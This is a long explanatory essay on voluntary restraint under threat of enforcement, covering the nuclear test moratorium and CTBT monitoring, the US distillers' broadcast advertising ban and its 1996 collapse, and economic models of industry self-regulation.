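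China and France each tested again before stopping in 1996. When China tested in October 1993, Clinton told the Energy Department to prepare for a possible American test, but he never ordered one. In 1995 President Chirac ended the French pause for a final series of eight tests, which he cut to six after protests and boycotts. France finished the series in January 1996. China set off its last declared explosion on 29 July 1996 and then announced its own moratorium.

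Neither country's tests led others to resume testing, probably because both series were clearly ending. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed to make it permanent on the understanding that a test ban would be ready by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). A nuclear power that kept testing after 1996 would have broken a bargain with more than 170 countries that had given up nuclear weapons.

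### A treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but not experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the negotiating conference in Geneva required consensus and ended in August 1996 without reaching it. The treaty's supporters therefore took it to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

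The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatories, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026 that a 179th state had ratified. But the treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999.

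| State | Tests | Last declared test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | September 1992 | Signed |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 715 | October 1990 | Signed; ratified in 2000 and withdrew in 2023 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | Not signed |
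| India | 3 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | Not signed |

(The American and British totals both include 24 joint tests, and explosions set off together at one site count as one test.)

A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying it. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council stated that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But a signatory can end this obligation by making clear that it no longer intends to join.

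### What the monitors can detect

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations. More than half are seismic. They can usually distinguish an explosion, which pushes rock outwards in every direction, from an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slide past each other and send out stronger sideways waves. They cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, so the network also has 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of these are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that fission produces and that can leak through cracks in the rock.

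CTBTO (2026) puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. That is a tenth of the size at which the Geneva scientists of 1958 expected to detect most underground tests. The network detected all six North Korean tests seismically, but detecting radioactive gas from them has depended on chance. A Canadian station picked up xenon about two weeks after the first test, in 2006. The stations found none after the second, and a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the third, in 2013.

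Seismic stations can detect a secret nuclear test of useful size within minutes, but proof that the explosion was nuclear takes weeks and may never come. Satellites can also photograph the drilling and cables that a large test requires, although American intelligence missed India's preparations in 1998.

For smaller explosions, the treaty allows a short-notice inspection of the suspicious site. These inspections can happen only once the treaty is in force, so the states that have not ratified it are also preventing the inspections that could settle an accusation.

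### Why the biggest testers can afford to stop

Plutonium and explosives change with age, and a government that relies on nuclear deterrence wants to know that its old warheads still work. American laboratories now check them using supercomputer simulations, powerful lasers that briefly recreate some of the conditions inside a weapon, and subcritical experiments, in which a conventional explosive compresses plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories' directors have reported year after year that they see no technical need for a nuclear test. France used its last series of nuclear tests partly to collect data for its own simulations.

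These substitutes make it easier to keep waiting, especially for the countries that tested most, because scientists check simulations against old test results. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that the United States has 1,054 tests to draw on, more than twenty times as many as China. The specialists Losey interviewed expected that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Unlike the strongest producer in a price war, the country that is ahead in nuclear testing would lose most from a widespread return to testing.

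By the same reasoning, China has a strong motive to learn more than it did from its 45 tests. It cannot test openly without freeing other countries to test too, so any temptation would be to conduct small, hidden explosions. This makes the recent American accusation against China easier to believe, but it is not evidence that the accusation is true.

Substitutes for testing also make the halt shallower, in Downs and colleagues' sense, than three decades without an American test would suggest. A power that trusts its simulations gives up much less by not testing than the United States or the Soviet Union did in 1958, but it still gives up something. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, argues that the ban impedes the development of new and more advanced warheads. A military would be reluctant to rely on a radically new, untested design.

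### Three countries that tested anyway

India tested on 11 May 1998 and announced two more explosions on 13 May, whose combined yield it put below one kiloton. Seismologists abroad found no trace of the 13 May explosions, a rare case of a government announcing explosions that monitors had missed. Pakistan replied with tests on 28 and 30 May. Neither country had signed the CTBT, and India had objected for years that the treaty let the established powers keep their arsenals.

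India's tests also ended the American legal ban on testing, since the 1992 law was to lapse as soon as another country tested. From then on, American restraint was a matter of policy rather than law, and Clinton chose to keep it. An American test would not have revealed anything about India's bombs or helped contain them, and it would have wrecked the treaty Clinton was asking the Senate to approve.

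The United States and Japan responded with economic sanctions on India and Pakistan, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the tests. Unlike the cartel in Green and Porter's model, these governments could punish only the offenders, without testing anything themselves. The punishment was fairly mild, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. India and Pakistan have nevertheless kept to the moratoria they declared after their tests.

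North Korea tested in 2006 and five more times up to 2017. Increasingly heavy UN sanctions did not stop it, but no other country resumed testing in response. As with the Indian and Pakistani tests, the larger powers were already far ahead and kept their lead without testing. The United States, Russia and China would probably react very differently to a test by one of the three, because each judges its own arsenal partly against those of the other two.

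### The threats and accusations of 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT. President Putin presented this as matching the American position, and Russia said it would not test unless the United States did. The same year, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, published satellite images of what he considered worrying activity at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites.

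On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. It was unclear what he meant. No country was openly setting off nuclear explosions, though Russia had just tested new nuclear-powered delivery systems. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests American warheads. Four days after the post, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would involve the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called resuming tests a responsible way to keep the arsenal credible. In early November Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

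Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a UN conference in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes (AFP, 2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired the day before. China's ambassador in Geneva called the accusation "merely a pretext" for American testing, according to Newsday.

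The monitors could not settle the matter. On the day of the speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date of the alleged test, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) publicised a Chinese ambassador citing his statement as a rebuttal. Eleven days later, Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a Japanese institute's comment, presents both statements together. They are compatible, because the events were far below the 500-tonne threshold and a signal that weak can have many causes. But the first statement did less to clear China than Chinese officials implied. In October 2025, the day after Trump's post, Floyd had said the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon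 test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). That claim is plainly too strong for very small explosions.

The American claim depends on decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors. In a decoupled test, it explodes inside a large chamber, where the surrounding air muffles the shock. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, compares this to a stealth aircraft that looks small on radar in its announcement of a new experiment (NNSA, 2026).

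Some arithmetic shows how much difference this could make. A common rule for explosions in hard rock relates the magnitude m of the seismic signal to the yield Y in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, gives the magnitude of the 2020 event as 2.75. The rule for converting magnitude to yield implies about 5 tonnes for an ordinary explosion. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the cavity weakened the signal roughly seventyfold. With the same reduction, the 2020 signal could have come from an explosion of almost 400 tonnes. That fits the American description, but a small earthquake or a modest chemical blast could also have produced the signal. The rule is also rough at such low magnitudes, and a cavity in hard rock may behave differently from one in salt.

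The United States may have better evidence than it has published, but the Arms Control Association notes that nobody has independently confirmed the accusation and that data from civilian seismic networks are inconclusive. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives and released tracer substances in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to recognise decoupled explosions. The experiment may improve detection, though Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, reports that China had already accused Washington of looking for excuses to resume testing.

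### Whether the norm still holds

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the half century before the CTBT, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly carried out any. Despite Trump's order, his administration took no active steps towards explosive tests in the first eight months of 2026, as Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, acknowledged that September. Kimball also expects strong opposition from Congress and the public if the administration tries to resume them. Testing first would give China and Russia an excuse to follow, and the United States would gain little that its simulations do not already provide.

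Kimball thinks the White House is still exploring its options, and says that nobody can take the moratorium for granted. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief told a UN meeting in August that even contemplating a resumption was dangerous. Testing also has political support outside the government. In November, Bolt (2026) reported in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, wanted tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack. Simulations of old warheads do not fully answer that question. Underground tests could help by exposing equipment to radiation, but setting off a weapon at high altitude to study its electromagnetic pulse would break the 1963 treaty as well as the moratorium.

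The norm against large, open tests looks strong, because whoever tests first will take the blame and all three major powers will then be free to test. The norm against very small tests is much weaker. Russia promises not to test unless the United States does, and Trump wants to test on an equal basis with countries that he believes are already testing. Both positions depend on what a government believes or chooses to assert about the other side, rather than on what the other side has done. A faint tremor at a Chinese test site could therefore end the moratorium even if nobody had cheated, just as price wars in Green and Porter's model can start without any firm cheating.

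The moratorium could also erode without formally ending. If the United States answered suspected small explosions with small explosions of its own, the halt would cover only tests above roughly 500 tonnes, which monitors can detect. The negotiators of 1960 nearly agreed on a treaty with a similar gap for small underground tests, but they proposed to cover that gap with a moratorium.

Visits to the test sites might prevent this. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments, using radiation detectors to confirm that no chain reaction had started. Campaigners had proposed similar measures in 2005, which some governments called premature. On 6 October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal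 visits to nuclear sites* (2026) repeats CNN's report that China raised the idea first. The Chinese news site Guancha reported that the talks also covered test sites, and stressed that the talks were informal and that China still rejected three-way disarmament negotiations with the United States and Russia.

A visit would probably reveal little about June 2020. Radioactive xenon loses half its strength about every five days, so any gas from that summer is long gone, and neither country is likely to let the other drill for debris. Regular visits would be more useful for the future because they would make it riskier to prepare a hidden chamber or run a forbidden experiment. They would also expose secrets at working weapons sites, as Khrushchev feared in 1962. The proposal reportedly came from Beijing, which is notable because China now has the smaller arsenal and the thinner test record.

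## The US distillers' ban on broadcast advertising and its collapse in 1996

American distillers kept liquor advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required them to. Anyone with a radio or a television could detect a breach, which made breaches far easier to detect than small nuclear tests. The ban still collapsed in November 1996, five months after a large distiller openly broke it on a Texas station, because by then the other distillers wanted to advertise too.

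### A concession after Prohibition

National Prohibition ended in December 1933. Two months later the Federal Radio Commission, which licensed stations, reminded broadcasters that millions of listeners did not drink and that many were children. Stations that ignored this would have to justify renewing their licences at a hearing. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) told stations that the commission had no specific authority to make a formal rule about liquor advertising, and that the warning seemed to cover only hard liquor, not beer or table wine.

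The distillers adopted an advertising code that October, according to their trade association, now called the Distilled Spirits Council (2019). In 1936 the association resolved that its members would not advertise on radio. Its spokeswoman Elizabeth Board said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* (1996) that no document explains why. She described the ban as an olive branch from companies that were grateful to have their licences back and unsure of their political position. When television arrived, the distillers treated it as "radio with pictures" and applied the ban to it too.

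Distillers had good reason to be nervous in 1948. That April a Senate committee held hearings on a bill to ban alcohol advertisements from all interstate media (*Liquor Advertising*, 1948). Minnick counts ten failed campaigns in Congress against alcohol advertising between 1943 and 1958 (*Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned*). Time reported that supporters of a ban filled all 555 seats at one hearing and spilled into the aisles and onto the window ledges. Distillers stood to lose newspaper and magazine advertising as well, so giving up broadcasting was a small sacrifice to protect it.

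### Why members kept to it

Distillers also lost little by observing the ban, because their closest competitors weren't advertising on air either. If liquor advertising mostly moves drinkers from one brand to another, a ban that every distiller observes may even save them all money.

The distillers' association had only a few large companies to coordinate. In 1996 its eight-member board represented the producers of about 90 percent of the spirits sold in the United States, according to *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998), the fullest account of the repeal, published in the libertarian policy magazine *Regulation*. The association spent almost nothing on policing the ban, because temperance groups did it for free. The head of the National Temperance League told *Television Digest* in 1958 that members across the country were "on their toes" for liquor advertisements.

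A few distillers advertised on the air in the early 1960s despite the ban. In August 1961 Publicker, a Philadelphia distiller that did not belong to the association, began advertising a bourbon on about 30 stations and a blended whiskey in more than 20 markets. The association said it knew of no breach by a member, according to Broadcasting Telecasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961). But in 1964 WQXR, the radio station of *The New York Times*, offered late-evening slots to distillers, and Time reported that Schenley and a Scotch brand bought all of them. Schenley was one of the country's largest distillers, so later accounts of an unbroken half century overstate how well the ban held. The ban survived, perhaps because a few small campaigns took little business from other distillers.

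### Stations that turned the money down

A distiller that wanted to break the ban also had to find a station willing to run its ads. The broadcasters' association had its own code, which prohibited hard liquor advertising. In 1958 about 60 percent of television stations subscribed to the code, but only 19 percent of radio stations did. The association said nearly all the others followed the liquor rule anyway.

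The distillers' ban and the broadcasters' code worked separately. A Florida radio station that had offered to take liquor advertisements in January 1958 told Television Digest months later, "We haven't had a bite." Publicker was willing to advertise, but stations that saw nothing wrong with liquor commercials refused its advertisements because they felt bound by the code.

Broadcasters mainly feared that liquor commercials would provoke Congress into banning beer and wine commercials as well. In a survey at a 1958 broadcasters' conference, 65 percent approved of a Wisconsin station's plan to accept liquor advertising, but only 9 percent were accepting any themselves. Three years later, two senior senators warned the broadcasters' association that Congress would legislate if self-regulation failed (Paisner, *Spirits on the Air*, 1961). The broadcasters' code ended after an antitrust case in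 the early 1980s, but the major networks kept refusing liquor advertising under their own policies.

### How waiting became expensive

Brewers and winemakers had never joined the ban, and brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits fell from 44 to 29 percent of the American alcohol market while beer rose from 45 to 59 percent, according to *Regulation*. Distillers sold about 200 million cases in 1979, their best year, and 135 million in 1996.

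It is unclear how much of this decline the ban caused. Industry analysts also blamed healthier habits, stricter drink-driving laws, a move away from strong drinks and competition from new beverages. But distillers came to believe the ban was hurting them. Frank Coleman of the Distilled Spirits Council later told Minnick that it had been "not the world's greatest decision", because television had become so central to American life and brewers were advertising heavily on it.

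Cable television let the distillers advertise without the networks. Cable channels do not hold broadcast licences, so they had less to fear from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the successor to the Federal Radio Commission. In the autumn of 1995 an advertising agency approached CNN, Comedy Central and other cable channels about commercials for Absolut vodka, which Seagram sold in the United States. At about the same time, Seagram executives set out their strategy in a 27-page memorandum. They thought television had increased sales of products as different as cameras and nicotine patches, and they wanted to reach drinkers under thirty. They decided to start quietly on cable or local stations rather than announce that they were abandoning the ban.

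### A whiskey advertisement in Corpus Christi

In March 1996 Seagram showed a commercial for Crown Royal whiskey during an equestrian event on cable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). In June it bought a month of advertisements on KRIS-TV, an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas. The advertisements show a dog labelled an obedience school graduate carrying a newspaper, and a second dog, the "valedictorian", carrying a bottle of whiskey. Seagram executive Arthur Shapiro told the Associated Press (1996) that distillers should have access to television and radio "in the same manner as beer and wine".

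Starting small let Seagram see the consequences of a breach before it spent much money. President Clinton criticised the company, but in the autumn it resumed the commercials and expanded to other stations. Two smaller competitors took steps to follow. United Distillers, which sold Johnnie Walker, told *The Christian Science Monitor* that it had no plans to advertise but fully supported Seagram's right to do so. By October a majority of the association's members favoured repeal, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. On 7 November the policy board voted unanimously to let members advertise on radio and television.

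### Why the association followed the defector

The Distilled Spirits Council had no strong penalty for members that broke its code. Its *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* (2018) explains that a review board "urges" companies to change or withdraw advertisements that violate the code. The Council also claims in the report that members had complied with every decision of the board for decades. Seagram broke the ban for five months, so either the board never ruled on its commercials or the Council did not count them.

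Seagram was also the second largest distiller in the country, according to the Washington Examiner's *William Jefferson Comstock*. Expelling it would have weakened the association and left Seagram free to advertise. The other members could have retaliated by advertising too, but most of them wanted to do that anyway, so they had little to fear from the end of the agreement.

The danger of a new law had also receded. On 13 May 1996, in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island*, the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on advertising liquor prices, which made any broad ban on truthful alcohol advertising harder to defend in court. Chuck Ross, an editor at *Advertising Age*, told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Seagram would gain either way. If the public accepted its commercials, it could compete with beer on television, and if there was a backlash, Congress might take beer off the air as well.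 This is a guess about Seagram's motives, but a law covering all alcohol would have hurt brewers much more than distillers, which made the threat of one a weaker deterrent to distillers.

### The reaction in Washington

Two days after the vote, Clinton told the distillers to "get back on the ban" in *The President's Radio Address* (1996). He said they had stayed off the air for half a century simply because it was right, and that they were now exposing children to liquor advertisements. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the repeal a mistake, and FCC chairman Reed Hundt called it dangerous for children. Representative Joseph Kennedy had introduced a bill in June to turn the voluntary ban into law, but it did not pass. After the repeal, he promised to try again, but then acknowledged that Congress was unlikely to vote on a ban.

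The regulators were divided. Alaska, ten other states and Puerto Rico petitioned the FCC to prohibit liquor commercials, and in April 1997 President Clinton asked the agency to study their effect on underage drinking. FCC commissioner Quello (1997) told Congress that the agency had neither the jurisdiction nor the expertise to settle the matter, and had never acted on television advertising without specific instructions from lawmakers. In July the commission split two to two on opening an inquiry, which blocked the proposal for that year. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive and unfair advertising, was already investigating alcohol commercials, but its consumer protection director said it would be hard to justify treating liquor differently from beer and wine.

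None of this brought the distillers back, but it had more effect on broadcasters, who needed the FCC to renew their licences. "They control the whole thing," a sales executive at one station said in the Los Angeles Times' *TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram*.

### The networks hold out, and NBC wavers

ABC, CBS and Fox said they would still refuse liquor commercials. NBC also kept its policy, but let its stations decide for local broadcasts. Most large cable channels also refused. In early 1998 only about fifty local and cable stations were showing liquor advertisements.

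*Regulation* attributes these refusals to fear of a public outcry and of losing beer advertising. Robert Johnson, who ran Black Entertainment Television, one of the few channels to accept liquor ads, thought the networks did not want to anger Hundt while the FCC was deciding whether to charge broadcasters for new digital channels. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the FCC gave them the channels free in April 1997 and the networks were still refusing liquor ads a year later (*Los Angeles Times*, 1998).

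Smaller outlets gradually began to accept spirits advertisements. By about 2002, some 200 local television stations, 2,000 radio stations and 200 cable systems had done so, according to the association's figures in Broadcasting & Cable's *Does TV need a nip*.

In December 2001, during a severe advertising slump, NBC became the first broadcast network to accept liquor advertisements. Marketing Week's *Prohibition persists on the airwaves of America* put NBC's deal with the maker of Smirnoff vodka at a reported $2 million. The first commercials promoted designated drivers, and ordinary product advertisements were to follow. The American Medical Association and Mothers Against Drunk Driving objected. Thirteen members of Congress warned NBC of stricter regulation, and the leaders of both parties on the House and Senate commerce committees asked the network to reconsider.

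Under pressure, NBC gave up its plan to air liquor advertising on 20 March 2002, before any product advertisements had run. A spokesman for the distillers said in PBS NewsHour's *NBC to Stop Airing Liquor Ads* (2002) that brewers' lobbying was partly to blame, because "beer wants the marketplace to itself". The threat of legislation still deterred a network with a lot of beer revenue to lose, more than five years after it had stopped deterring distillers. Liquor commercials therefore stayed off the national broadcast networks long after the distillers had ended their ban.

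### Spending and drinking after the repeal

Distillers spent $87.8 million on advertising in the first half of 1996 and $385 million in the whole of 2000, according to the same research firm. Annual spending therefore roughly doubled, though the comparison is imprecise because liquor companies may spend more before Christmas. But Engle (2001), in *NBC tastes of TV's forbidden fruit (cocktail)*, reports that $289 million of the 2000 total went to magazines, so radio and television together received at most a quarter of the money. Brewers still spent far more than distillers in 2022, when Beverage Industry put advertising at nearly $760 million for beer, $261 million for whiskey and $104 million for vodka.

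Spirits sales also recovered. *Media Substitution in Advertising* (Frank, 2006) examined American liquor brands from 1994 to 2004, when the industry's sales and advertising both grew substantially. It found that companies could easily substitute one advertising medium for another, so a ban on television alone would not reduce liquor sales. If this is right, the old ban may have cost distillers less than they thought and probably did little to reduce drinking.

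Other American studies mostly agree about total drinking. *Broadcast Advertising and U.S. Demand for Alcoholic Beverages* (Nelson, 1999) found that advertising had little or no effect on demand between 1977 and 1994, but its data end before the repeal and so cannot show the effect of spirits commercials. A study of 1971 to 2011, described in the University of Texas at Austin's *On Alcohol and Advertising*, found that consumption per person stayed fairly constant and only the shares of beer, wine and spirits changed. This supports the distillers' complaint that brewers could use television to take customers from them.

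The evidence on young people is more worrying. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* (Jernigan, Ross and colleagues, 2013) reports that young people's exposure to alcohol commercials rose by 71 percent between 2001 and 2009, largely because of spirits advertising on cable. High school students, especially binge drinkers, drank more spirits over roughly the same period. This does not prove that the commercials caused the drinking, but *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, a review for the World Health Organization's cancer agency, concludes that alcohol marketing does cause young people to drink more. It also cites a 7.1 percent fall in drinking associated with Norway's 1975 ban on marketing nearly all alcoholic drinks in every medium. The American ban probably had a much smaller effect, because it left beer commercials and print advertisements for liquor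 untouched.

The industry replaced the ban with weaker promises. By 2003 alcohol companies had agreed not to advertise on programmes where they expected more than 30 percent of the audience to be under 21. Jernigan and colleagues checked 40 programmes popular with young people in 25 local markets in 2010, and found that almost a quarter of the alcohol advertisements had audiences above this limit. They chose the programmes where breaches were most likely, so the rate across all television was probably lower.

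### Unfair rule or broken promise

The distillers argued that a standard serving of beer, wine or spirits contains the same amount of alcohol, and that drink-driving laws, the drinking age and warning labels treat all three the same. They said the ban encouraged people to think of spirits as more harmful by keeping only spirits off the air. The Roanoke Times' *Liquor Makers Repeal Ad Ban* (1996) reports that the head of the beer wholesalers' association supported their right to advertise but called the comparison foolish, because a real gin and tonic may contain as much alcohol as one and a half beers.

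The distillers were largely right that the rule was inconsistent, and Clinton's requests to the FCC shared this flaw by leaving out beer and wine. The inconsistency was a good argument for treating all alcohol alike, but that could just as well mean taking beer off the air, so it was a poor answer to parents who wanted fewer alcohol advertisements of any kind.

Clinton's charge of a broken promise fits Seagram better than the association. Seagram broke a rule it still nominally accepted, after planning how to do so quietly. The association changed its rule openly, by a vote, and the ban had no end date or termination condition for the vote to violate. Clinton also left out the political pressure that helped produce the ban. Still, the distillers had presented their restraint as social responsibility for decades. The public could reasonably have expected them to show that the danger to children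 had passed, but they argued mainly that the ban was unfair to them.

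## The threat of legislation as a support for voluntary restraint

The threat that lawmakers will impose stricter rules if voluntary restraint fails can take the place of punishment by rivals, but only as long as the law seems likely. American distillers began broadcasting commercials once they had less to fear from Congress, while a network that still feared Congress backed out of showing them. The threat also gives each firm a reason to leave the restraint to its competitors.

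### What a threat is worth

Let V be what restraint costs an industry, L what a law would cost it, and p the probability that lawmakers will pass the law if the industry does nothing. If restraint removes the threat completely, it is worth its cost when

V ≤ p × L

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) uses a more general version of this condition. If a law would cost the industry $100 million a year and has a 30 percent chance of passing, its expected cost is $30 million a year, so the industry should accept a code of conduct that costs $20 million a year but not one that costs $40 million. If the chance drops to 15 percent, the expected cost falls to $15 million, and the industry should reject even the $20 million code.

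Restraint seldom removes the threat completely. If the law might still pass with probability q, and its cost would come on top of the code's, the condition becomes

V ≤ (p − q) × L

A code that only halves the 30 percent chance is therefore worth at most $15 million. If lawmakers intend to act regardless of what the industry does, the threat of legislation gives the industry no reason to hold back in the meantime.

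### Why each firm leaves it to the others

If the industry instead consists of ten equal firms, each would pay $2 million a year for the code and $10 million for the law. If all ten comply, the 30 percent risk disappears, which is worth $3 million to each. But if each firm's conduct changes the risk by only 3 percentage points, complying saves that firm $300,000 and costs it $2 million. Each firm then does better by free-riding, leaving the restraint to others while sharing the benefit, whatever the others do. With n equal firms, complying is worthwhile for an individual firm only if V ≤ p × L / n, so the threat must be ten times as large for ten firms as for one.

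The problem disappears if lawmakers will act as soon as any firm abandons restraint. Each firm then compares its $2 million with the full $3 million and complies. A legislator who wants restraint from a whole industry should therefore base the threat on the worst firm's conduct rather than the industry average.

Free-riding does not always ruin an agreement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to reduce the total to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. If one firm refuses to cut, the other can still meet the target by cutting 4 units instead of 2. The table shows each firm's profit, with firm A's first.

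| | Firm B cuts | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A cuts | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm A refuses | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If A expects B to cut, A refuses and earns 100 instead of 96. If A expects B to refuse, A cuts and earns 84, because it would keep only 64 after the tax. One firm therefore makes all the cuts, and the industry meets its target. Dawson and Segerson found the same pattern in larger industries, where some firms take part and the rest free-ride.

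The threat of legislation can support voluntary limits on pollution even when some firms don't take part, because others can cut more to make up for them. But a moratorium on a single dangerous act, such as a forbidden experiment, needs nearly everyone to take part, because others can't make up for a violation by running fewer experiments.

### How strict a voluntary deal will be

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a firm that bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, lawmakers may impose a requirement. In *On Coordination of Abatement* (2011), De Vries calls this the seminal work on how strict voluntary targets will be.

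In a simplified example of this bargaining, a cut of x units costs the firm x², and society's net gain after that cost is 20x − x². The best cut is 10 units, and the law would require that cut, which would cost the firm 100. If the law has a 36 percent chance of passing, the firm expects to lose 36 without a deal, so it will agree to cut at most 6 units. The regulator expects a net gain of 36 without a deal, so it will accept a cut of at least 2. They can settle between 2 and 6 units, depending on who bargains better. If the law's chance of passing rises to 64 percent, the range rises to 4 to 8 units.

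If the law has a 36 percent chance of passing, trying to pass it would produce an average cut of 3.6 units. A voluntary deal may therefore be stricter or laxer than that average, and both sides' agreement to it does not show which. In their companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that a deal acceptable to both sides always exists when there is a single firm, and that the deal is generally stricter when the law is more likely to pass.

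A sufficiently likely law can lead to the socially best cut if the firm has a cheaper way to cut pollution than the law would allow. In the example, if obeying the law cost the firm 150 instead of 100, a two-thirds chance of a law would be enough to make it accept the full 10 units. But Glachant (2004) finds that when firms can lobby the legislature and nobody can fully enforce a voluntary deal, the deal never reaches the best level, though it sometimes does better than the law that would have passed after lobbying.

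### Toxic releases in American states

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; final version 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested whether a stronger threat produces more restraint. They followed releases of 17 toxic chemicals in the American states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40 percent in that period, although by their account no regulation required it. A 1986 law had made factories report their releases, so citizens could see for the first time what local plants emitted.

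Because nobody can directly observe how likely a law is to pass, Maxwell and colleagues used the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents as a proxy. They reasoned that people who already belong to such groups can press for a law more easily. But membership might also depend on pollution, since people who care about the environment may prefer to live in clean states. The researchers therefore first predicted membership from characteristics such as education and voting, then compared the predicted figures with releases per dollar of goods shipped.

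One more conservation group member per thousand residents was associated with releases about 5 percent below the average state's rate. The average state had only 2.2 members per thousand, so the association is modest, and it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. States with more educated residents and more conservationists may also differ in other ways, such as what their factories make or how much bad publicity hurts a local employer. The result fits the theory that companies cut releases because they feared legislation, but it would also fit if they were simply embarrassed.

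In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of these 17 chemicals voluntarily, which may have signalled that rules would follow. The same paper also reports that these releases fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other reported chemicals. But the agency had chosen the 17 as priorities, so companies may have had other reasons to start with them.

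### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after a decade in which the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The most damaging event for the industry's reputation had been the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets and reported on its own progress. No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

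In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below the level predicted by its size and line of business, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals.

Firms that joined the programme were already dirtier than their competitors, and they improved no faster. In some of King and Lenox's models they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when the comparison allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that the programme had no visible benefit for its members' emissions. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members.

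King and Lenox thought that membership might hide poor performance, since outsiders could not easily tell a diligent member from an idle one. They also acknowledged other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were, and the programme may have improved safety in ways that emissions data do not show.

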